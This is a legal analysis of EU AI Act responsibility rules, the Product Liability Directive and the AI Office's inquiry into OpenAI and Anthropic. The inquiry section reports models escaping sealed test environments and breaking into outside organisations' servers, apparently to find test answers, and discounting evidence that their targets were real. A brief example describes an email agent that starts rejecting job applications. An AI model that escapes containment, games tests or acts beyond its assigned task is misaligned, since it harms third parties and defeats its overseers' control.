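The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. The July 2026 amendment specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. If the vendor knows that its software marks down applicants with career breaks, it must tell the retailer when this matters for compliance. An original provider that breaches this duty can now be fined up to the Act's general limit. The vendor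 may still protect its trade secrets, but the Act does not specify how much it can withhold for that reason.

The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits the maker of a general chat system, but it seems not to help the hiring software vendor, whose product was already high-risk.

An employer that ignores such an exclusion takes on all the provider's duties but has no right under this provision to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Without them, it could hardly complete a conformity assessment, so the lawful course would usually be to stop using the system. If the system wrongly rejected an applicant in the meantime, the employer would be the only company answerable as provider, even though it knew the least about the model.

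The scope of the exception is also unclear. Schnurr asks whether a written exclusion is enough or whether the original provider must also block high-risk uses technically. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so a provider that serves thousands of customers online may never learn that one of them needs its help.

### Contracts with suppliers

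Article 25(4) requires companies that supply part of a high-risk system, without becoming its provider, to have a written agreement with the provider that lets it comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

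These agreements work best when the provider knows its suppliers. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), describes a provider that rents a model through a cloud platform. The provider has a contract with the platform, but perhaps not with the model's developer or the firm that supplied data for further training. An AI agent may also use a search engine while it works, and the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. The search engine may be free to use, but it is rarely open-source, so the exemption would not normally apply.

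The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The deployer is not a party to the contracts, so if the ambulance service wants to know how the speech recognition component handles regional accents, it has to ask the software company or negotiate its own agreement with the supplier.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

Separate rules apply to companies that modify general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its change significantly affects the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, the threshold is 10^24.

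A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then one third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 if it does not. A company that crosses the threshold for a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and training data.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually needs far less computation than this, so most companies that adapt a model will not become model providers. They can still become providers of high-risk systems, because Article 25(1) has no compute threshold.

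Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of what a change does. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg imagine a model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained several reports of similar accusations at the same institution. Such training could take very little computing power. They propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. Their test would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a small company would find it harder to predict the result.

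### When everyone has followed the rules

The division between provider and deployer is hardest to apply when neither seems to have done anything wrong. Suppose the ambulance software has learned to associate a smoke alarm's low-battery beep with harmless calls, because many calls with that beep in its training data were false alarms. A man with chest pain calls from a flat where an alarm is beeping. The model gives him priority 4, the call handler accepts it, and he dies before the ambulance arrives. The software company had tested the model on a representative set of calls, and the ambulance service had followed every instruction.

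Whether the software company broke its duties depends on how specifically it had to foresee the problem, and no court has yet decided this. If a court defines the risk as "irrelevant sounds affect the ranking", the company should probably have tested for it, because developers know that models can pick up irrelevant patterns and background noise is an obvious place to look for them. The company probably complied if the court asks only about the beeping smoke alarm, since hardly anyone would have predicted its effect. The broader definition seems better suited to a duty to manage risks, because almost any failure looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail.

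Even on the broader reading, some errors will remain that nobody had a duty to prevent. Frohnapfel and colleagues regard predictive multiplicity, where models with the same overall accuracy make different errors, as inherent in training and not a failure by the provider. Another such model might have sent the ambulance at once and made its mistake with a different caller.

If neither the ambulance service nor the software company broke a duty, no authority can fine them for the man's death. The ambulance service must still report the death as a serious incident once it has identified the software's part in it, and must suspend the software if the risk continues. The software company must investigate and correct the fault. Once both know about the beep, a second death from the same cause would be much harder to excuse. The Act therefore protects later callers more than the first victim, whose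 family must seek compensation under product liability or national tort law.

A failure can also result from how several systems interact. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model in a way that its original assessment allowed for, and neither system undergoes a substantial modification. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but they now differ from those the second vendor used to test its alarm system, which may miss a patient whose condition is getting worse.

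Only the hospital can see the whole chain. An authority might argue that the hospital controlled the data passing from one system to the other and should have checked that it was still suitable. This is a plausible reading of Article 26, but such checks would require technical knowledge that many hospitals lack. The vendors would also have to tell the hospital about changes that look harmless to them.

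AI agents make it even harder to identify who is responsible. For example, a manager might ask an AI assistant with access to their email to keep the inbox tidy, and the assistant might start rejecting job applications. It would then be doing high-risk work, although neither its maker nor the employer chose that purpose. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes does not fit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. CERRE (2025) adds that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices. Giving an agent broad access without limits is such a choice, but Article 25 does not clearly make an employer the provider for doing so.

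### When the system is not high-risk

Most deployers of AI have none of the duties in Article 26, because their systems are not high-risk. Hacker and Holweg describe an industrial maintenance AI assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Because the documents are out of date, the assistant gives a technician the wrong procedure and puts the technician in danger. If the assistant is not used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk and is not a safety component, the Act does not require the company to check the documents, monitor the answers or keep logs.

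A few rules apply regardless of risk level, though none of them would have required anyone to update the maintenance manual. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. Nobody may use AI for the practices the Act prohibits.

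An authority can also find that a provider wrongly classified its system as low-risk and order the provider to comply. That power would not help the technician if the classification was correct. Whether the employer should have checked the documents would then depend on workplace safety law and liability law.

### Disagreement over the division

Critics objected to the Act's division of responsibility before it became law. In *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued that the Commission's 2021 proposal relied too heavily on product safety law. It placed most duties on the first provider, as if AI were a finished product, although AI systems pass between several parties and change with their setting. She also objected that the proposal gave no role to the people AI affects. Engler and Renda criticised the proposal's "linear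 view", in which one company places a system on the market and is responsible for it, and described seven different arrangements that occur in practice.

The final Act addressed part of this criticism by adding duties for providers of general-purpose models, impact assessments by some deployers, a right to complain and a limited right to an explanation. But its rules still depend on identifying one provider for each high-risk system.

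*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) raises a deeper objection. It argues that an AI service often depends on several companies, each of which controls only part of it. Each company can also see only so far along the supply chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The ambulance service may know its software company, and the software company may know its cloud platform, but neither knows who labelled the training data. A few large suppliers also set the terms for many customers. Giving a company a duty therefore does little good if the company lacks the information or bargaining power to fulfil it.

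Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends dividing responsibility according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Developers control the design, training data and built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses the system, for which tasks and with what human checks. For example, the developer of a language model cannot ensure that a trained person is present in an ambulance control room, and the ambulance service cannot retrain the model. If everyone were responsible for everything, each company might also rely on the others to find problems.

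This defence is convincing when one side clearly caused the error, for example by leaving a call handler untrained or using a faulty training set. It is weaker when both sides contributed. Hacker and Holweg describe the output of a customised model as the joint product of the original developer and the customiser. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can run the same input through both versions. If only the customised version produces the harmful answer, the customisation is the likely cause. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and a customisation may expose a weakness already in the original.

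The 2026 rules on disclosing failure modes address some of Cobbe and colleagues' objections, since they get information to the company that needs it. But they help only a company that has become the new provider, and the original provider can avoid them by excluding high-risk use. An ordinary deployer still relies mainly on the instructions it receives.

### The human overseer as a safeguard

The Act relies heavily on human oversight to catch what design and testing have missed, which can put the blame on the person with the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, because the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.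 In both, attention centred on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

The call handler in the ambulance example could easily end up in this position. The handler could change priority 4 to priority 1, but had only seconds to decide and did not know that a beep had affected the ranking. Individual employees do not face fines under the AI Act for this, because its duties fall on the ambulance service. A disciplinary procedure or criminal investigation might still focus on the handler for accepting the ranking.

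Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and compares their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. It finds that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a public body should have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

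Article 26 requires human overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is stricter than only requiring a human to be involved. A regulator could decide that a call handler with five seconds per call lacks the necessary support. But the article does not expressly require deployers to measure whether their overseers catch errors. The ambulance service could measure this by adding recorded calls with deliberately wrong priorities to training shifts and counting how many the handlers correct. If the handlers missed most of them, the service could no longer credibly treat them as a safeguard.

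## The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force, so the first test of its enforcement concerns general-purpose models. In the summer of 2026, models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during security tests and entered the computer systems of outside organisations. The Commission has demanded information from both companies and may soon open formal proceedings. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such security tests.

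### What happened in the tests

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026 and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, left a sealed test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for answers to the test.

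Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four such cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

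The difference between the two accounts could matter because the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. Anthropic set up its tests incorrectly, and checking the network connection might have caught the mistake. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be closed, so a dispute about negligence would depend on whether the company should have expected its models to get out.

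### From information requests to possible proceedings

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a few days after the second disclosure. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

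Press reports differ on when the companies received these requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers dates the first ones to 24 August. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission did not name any recipients then. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, first named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview that Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered on 12 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives October as the date of the requests to the two companies.

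The most likely explanation is that both companies were among the recipients in August and that the public learned this in October. In the autumn, the Commission may also have sent them separate questions about the incidents. It had certainly asked both for additional information by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a follow-up.

The first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Virkkunen told the Commission's panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55. In the follow-up, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there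 had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Four months after the first disclosure, the Commission was still asking for a basic fact, the number of incidents. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. They also maintain that AI systems attacked European IT systems in such incidents, although the Commission had yet to establish publicly where the EU was affected.

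On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced any proceedings.

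Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Before it can fine a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. The maximum fine is the Act's general limit of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The same maximum applies to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, which may be easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

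The Commission can also demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal would not affect a model that OpenAI had never released. An order to improve the company's test environments could do more to prevent another break-in, if the Act covers them.

### Whether the Act covers the tests

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers therefore consider testing outside the Act's scope.

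The companies can strengthen this argument with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, OpenAI's unreleased model was not yet a general-purpose AI model when it entered Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI had no duty under Article 55 to assess the model's risks. The companies could add that EU law permits a fine only if the rule was clear enough for them to know they were breaking it.

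The Commission's strongest argument is the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. If the Act ignored everything that happens before sale, this word would have little effect. Once a provider knows that a model still in development will rank among the most capable, it must also tell the Commission, so at least one duty begins before release. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address, and the summer's incidents seem to have involved both.

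The companies can reply that a provider often continues to train a model that is already on sale, so "development" would still have meaning even if the Act did not cover unreleased models. They can also argue that a duty to notify the Commission of a new model does not necessarily imply a duty to contain it during tests. If the case reached court, the judges would have to decide whether the word "development" in Article 55 limits the exclusion in Article 2(8) or the exclusion limits Article 55.

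They might not need to answer that question for every model. Faegre Drinker contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol with a "more powerful unreleased model", which implies that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was available in the EU at the time, the test took place after the model reached the market, so the exclusion would not apply. The court would have to establish when each model first became available in the EU. It might also have to decide whether a test version, for example one with some safeguards switched off, is legally the same model as the one on sale.

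Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Commission could argue that the tests fell under this exception once the models reached the internet, but the argument seems weak because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. That describes a planned trial, such as testing a delivery robot on a public street, and nobody at OpenAI planned to try out its models on Hugging Face's real servers.

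A related question is whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, treats this question as open. Companies may use a model in their own legal or research departments long before they release it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months. If employees relied on a model for ordinary work, the company could not easily describe everything it did with that model as testing. But the summer's incidents happened during tests, so this argument would help the Commission only if the Commission also investigated how the companies used the models outside those tests.

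Article 2(6) of the Act separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion is less useful to the companies because they develop most of their models to sell.

Another difficulty is that the incidents the companies disclosed in July happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties were already in force, but the companies could argue that they cannot be fined for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that safeguards were still inadequate after that date.

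The AI Office could avoid much of the dispute by investigating how the companies manage the risks of the models they sell. If a developer uses the same test environment and monitoring tools for released and unreleased models, an unreleased model's escape would be evidence of a weakness that also affects products on the market, even if the escape itself did not breach the Act. The broad questions in the first requests would suit such a case. Bloomberg's sources described a bolder approach, in which the incidents themselves could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

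The Commission probably has the better argument if the model was already on sale in the EU. The Act's wording seems to favour the companies if no customer had ever used the model, although a court that gave more weight to the Act's purpose could disagree. On the companies' reading, a developer might keep its most dangerous model in a laboratory for years without having to assess the risk that it escapes.

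### The California lawsuits

OpenAI also faces two lawsuits in the United States over the Hugging Face incident. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed a complaint dated 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and of introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

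OpenAI might respond that its agents, not the company, broke in. LASST has tried to rule out this defence with section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is difficult if the company believed that the test environment was sealed. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The court may also ask whether LASST can sue, since the computers belonged to Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

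The State of California filed its own case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, on 16 November. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading public statements about its safety. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

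A fine under the AI Act would establish that a company had managed its risks badly, but the Commission would not have to decide whether an agent's break-in counts as the company's own act. The California court may have to decide that question in the LASST case. If it holds OpenAI responsible for what its agents did, other organisations could use the same reasoning to claim damages in California. A European company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to sue under national tort law, since the EU's Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons.

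LASST also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order would not depend on whether the AI Act's exclusion for testing applies. The state's case could establish whether OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, whereas the AI Act's fines for misleading information concern what companies tell the authorities.

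American procedure generally allows plaintiffs to demand internal documents and question employees under oath before trial. If the cases reach that stage without a settlement, this evidence could show what OpenAI's staff knew before the models got out. The Commission would need similar evidence to prove negligence, but it has to keep much of what it receives from companies confidential.

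## The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to fines, but people injured by AI products will have to seek compensation elsewhere, mainly under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. Member states may not give victims more or less protection than the Directive does, unless it allows them to, so its wording will decide many cases throughout the EU.

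### Software as a product

Lawyers used to disagree about whether product liability covered software, as Januschewsky notes. The Directive settles this by listing software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, or is supplied as an online subscription. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, count AI systems as software and treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer.

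Information is not a product under the directive, so it is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the injured user will argue that the chatbot is defective software, and the company will argue that the answer is information, like the text of an e-book. The user seems to have the better argument, because the program produces the answer by running and, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The company could still cite a Court of Justice ruling on printed health advice under the old directive.

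Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any commercial activity. The exemption ends if they charge for the software or, in most cases, if users provide personal data in exchange for it. Januschewsky doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer project's code into a robot arm is liable for faults in that code, but the volunteers are not.

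A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions. The German government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), gives the example of an autonomous car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. If the carmaker had agreed to the connection and a defect in the service caused the crash, the carmaker and the service provider are both liable. Ordinary internet access does not count as such a service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

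### Who can be sued

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | If the product is defective, even because of a component from another company that the manufacturer built in or agreed to |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had built it in or agreed to it |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
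| Fulfilment service provider (a company that stores, packs or ships goods for others) | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU |
| Distributor | If the victim can find none of the above in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product | If they do so outside the manufacturer's control and then sell it or put it into service |

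An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor if it leads the average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller.

Ordinary deployers are not on the list. The factory in the robot example neither designed the arm nor put its name on it, and it cannot correct the vision model. The Bundesregierung defends concentrating liability on the manufacturer by arguing that the manufacturer is usually best able to prevent defects. Januschewsky similarly reasons that a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT puts no product on the market but remains liable under the existing rules for mistakes in the letters.

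A deployer can become a manufacturer, though. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a factory that wrote its own person-detection software and ran it on its assembly line would be liable for defects in it. The definition also includes a company that has a product designed for it, but a factory that commissioned the software from an outside developer might argue that the developer put the product on the market when it delivered the software.

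The factory could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the robot. The Directive uses the relevant safety law's threshold for a substantial modification. If that law has none, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a hazard, increases one or changes the nature of one. For example, the factory might retrain the vision model on pictures of its staff in orange overalls, and the model might then fail to detect a visitor in a grey coat. If the robot maker did not agree to the retraining, the factory may be liable as the manufacturer of the modified robot, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part the retraining did not affect, such as a worn brake. If the robot maker did agree, the robot maker remains liable.

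This rule differs from the AI Act's rule on becoming a provider. An employer that uses an unmodified chat system to rank applicants may become a provider under the Act because it has changed the system's purpose. It probably does not become a manufacturer under the Directive, since the Directive requires a modification of the product.

### Which losses count

The Directive also covers the financial consequences of an injury, damaged property or lost private data, such as an injured worker's lost wages and medical costs. National law determines whether the victim can claim for pain and suffering, and how much. It also determines what relatives can claim if they suffer because of the victim's injury or death.

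Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, and Germany is abolishing its ceiling on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury.

The directive covers damage to property used for both work and private life, but not the loss of data used for both. If a self-employed photographer uses one laptop for both and a faulty AI program causes it to overheat and burn out, the directive covers the laptop because it was not used exclusively for work. It does not cover the client photos stored on it, because any professional use excludes data. It covers the family photos unless the photographer can restore them free of charge from a backup.

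Pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, does not by itself give rise to a claim under the directive. Nor do discrimination or breaches of privacy. This excludes much of the harm that AI systems cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. An agent that buys the wrong shares for a pensioner can cause a larger loss than many physical accidents, but the pensioner would have to rely on contract law or another legal basis.

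### When an AI system is defective

The test for a defect is objective, so it depends on the expectations of the public at large rather than on what the injured worker believed about the robot. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 are especially relevant to AI.

Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine user who loses concentration, so the robot maker has to expect that a tired worker will crouch beside the arm to pick up a screw. A warning in the manual does not make an otherwise defective robot safe.

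Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a model whose only task is to stop a robot from hitting people is similar. However, not every missed detection is a defect. Suppose the model recognises 999 out of 1,000 people who stand near the arm, but only 900 out of 1,000 who crouch. The robot maker will argue that nobody can expect perfect image recognition. The worker will reply that people crouch on assembly lines every day and that the model misses one in ten of them. The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. The worker's position looks stronger, particularly if a simple light barrier would have stopped the arm. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, but a court may consider it.

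If a product can continue to learn after sale, the court must consider how this affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The robot maker therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody programmed the arm to ignore crouching people. Read literally, the recital would make the manufacturer liable for every harmful surprise, but it cannot override Article 7, under which a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court will probably treat unexpected behaviour as strong but not conclusive evidence of a defect.

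The manufacturer's responsibility also lasts longer. The 1985 directive focused on when a product first reached the market. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that can still supply software updates keeps control of the product, and the court assesses the product as of the moment that control ends. If the robot maker can still update the arm in 2030, a court may apply the safety expectations of 2030. The robot maker is then liable if an update makes the model worse, or if it fails to supply an update that the arm needs to stay safe. The new directive does not itself require manufacturers to issue updates. If the robot maker supplies an update and the factory never installs it, the recitals treat the installation as beyond the robot maker's control. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective.

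Whether a product is defective also depends on the foreseeable effects of other products on it. If flashing lights on forklifts often confuse the robot's camera, the robot maker should have considered this, because forklifts are common in factories. A security hole can also be a defect, and the manufacturer then owes the victim full compensation even if a hacker exploited it.

Since every copy of a model version is normally identical, proof of a defect in one robot could help people injured by other robots running the same version. The directive's recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one proven defective. This comes from a Court of Justice ruling on pacemakers, and the recital links it to products with an especially high risk. It is uncertain whether courts would extend it to industrial robots.

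### Getting the evidence

A worker with a broken shoulder does not have the robot maker's test results. Article 9 lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure if they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The worker might submit medical records, the accident report and a colleague's statement that the arm did not slow down. The court could then order the robot maker to hand over its tests involving crouching people.

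Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to a document or hearing. The court may also order the robot maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the company has to compile for the case. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

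Article 9 applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. If the worker sues just the robot maker, Article 9 does not give access to training records that only the vision firm holds, which is a good reason to sue both companies. The factory may have the most useful evidence, such as maintenance records and camera logs, but it cannot be a defendant under the Directive, so the worker would have to obtain that evidence through national procedural law.

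The German government expects the new disclosure rule to cost very little. In its bill, it assumes about 10,000 product liability cases a year, with disclosure requests in about 1,000 of them, and estimates that each request will take a company 40 minutes. That may be enough time to find the manual for a simple appliance, but it looks far too low when a company has to locate and explain the training data behind an image recognition model.

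Some member states are writing new disclosure rules for product cases, while others are relying at least partly on existing procedure, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the Directive goes further than current Belgian law on producing documents.

### Presumptions of defect and causation

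Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof in several situations. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, or if the claimant proves that an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding, caused the damage during foreseeable use. A robot arm that suddenly swings far outside its programmed area would probably qualify. A missed detection is less obvious, because the robot maker can argue that the model stayed within its stated accuracy.

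Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. A broken shoulder is a typical injury from a robot that does not stop for people. Even if the robot maker proved that the arm was moving too fast to stop anyway, the speed could itself be a defect.

For AI, the most useful presumption may be the one for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. If the claimant still faces such difficulties after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. If an expert repeats the accident with a dummy and the arm fails to stop in 12 of 40 attempts, a court might find a defect and a causal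 link likely, even though the test does not prove what happened on the day of the accident.

The Directive does not define "likely". The recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national law often demands, so the threshold must be lower than that. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden describe the required difficulties of proof in less demanding terms than the Directive's "excessive". If their laws keep this wording, the same accident could lead to the presumption in Finland but not in Germany. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows such differences.

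The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The robot maker might, for example, produce logs showing that the model detected the worker in time and sent a stop signal, but that the factory had bypassed the stop circuit.

### How a breach of the AI Act can prove a defect

Under Article 10(2)(b), a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The Directive does not specify whether the AI Act contains such requirements. The Act is modelled on EU product safety law, with conformity assessments and CE marking, so courts will probably treat its technical requirements as mandatory safety requirements, at least for physical injuries.

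Suppose a surgical robot cuts a woman's artery because its AI model misjudged where the artery was. During her lawsuit, the maker has to disclose its technical documentation, which shows that it trained the model almost entirely on scans of men. She can argue that the maker violated Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires training data to be sufficiently representative. If the court agrees, it presumes that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

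Only some breaches of the Act have this effect. Requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight are meant to keep people safe. Failing to register a high-risk system in the EU database is also a breach, but registration is unlikely to have prevented the injury. The directive's recitals also include products that lack a legally required means of recording how they operate, which matches the AI Act's article on logs. If the hospital failed to train its surgeons, it breached its duties as a deployer, but this does not make the robot non-compliant.

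A market surveillance authority's decision can help the patient but does not settle the case. Courts must take recalls and similar measures into account, but under the recitals these do not in themselves create a presumption, so the patient still has to prove the breach behind the recall.

The delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties postpones most of this effect. The duties start only in August 2028 for medical devices, and a patient cannot rely on a breach of a duty that did not yet apply to the robot. The delay will affect some lawsuits until well into the 2030s. If the maker sold the surgical robot in March 2027 and never changed its design significantly, the AI Act's accuracy rules would not apply to it even if it injured a patient in 2035. The Directive would still apply, because its general time limit is ten years from the sale.

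Where the high-risk duties do not apply, claimants can still rely on breaches of older safety law, such as the rules for medical devices. They can also use the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, which does not require a breach of any rule.

A few parts of the AI Act already apply. Its ban on manipulative AI that causes significant harm might support a claim by someone who developed a serious mental illness because of such a system. The duties on general-purpose models look less useful. They concern documentation, copyright and risks to society as a whole, so a single victim would struggle to show that these duties are meant to prevent their injury.

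### Defences, and what nobody could have known

Article 11 releases a company from liability if it proves certain facts, for example that it never put the product on the market or that the defect exists because the product complies with legal requirements. The compliance defence covers cases in which the law forced the company to build the product in an unsafe way. A company is not released merely because its product met every applicable rule.

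A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. This defence is much weaker for AI because it does not apply if the defect results from software, a missing safety update, a connected service or a substantial modification, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

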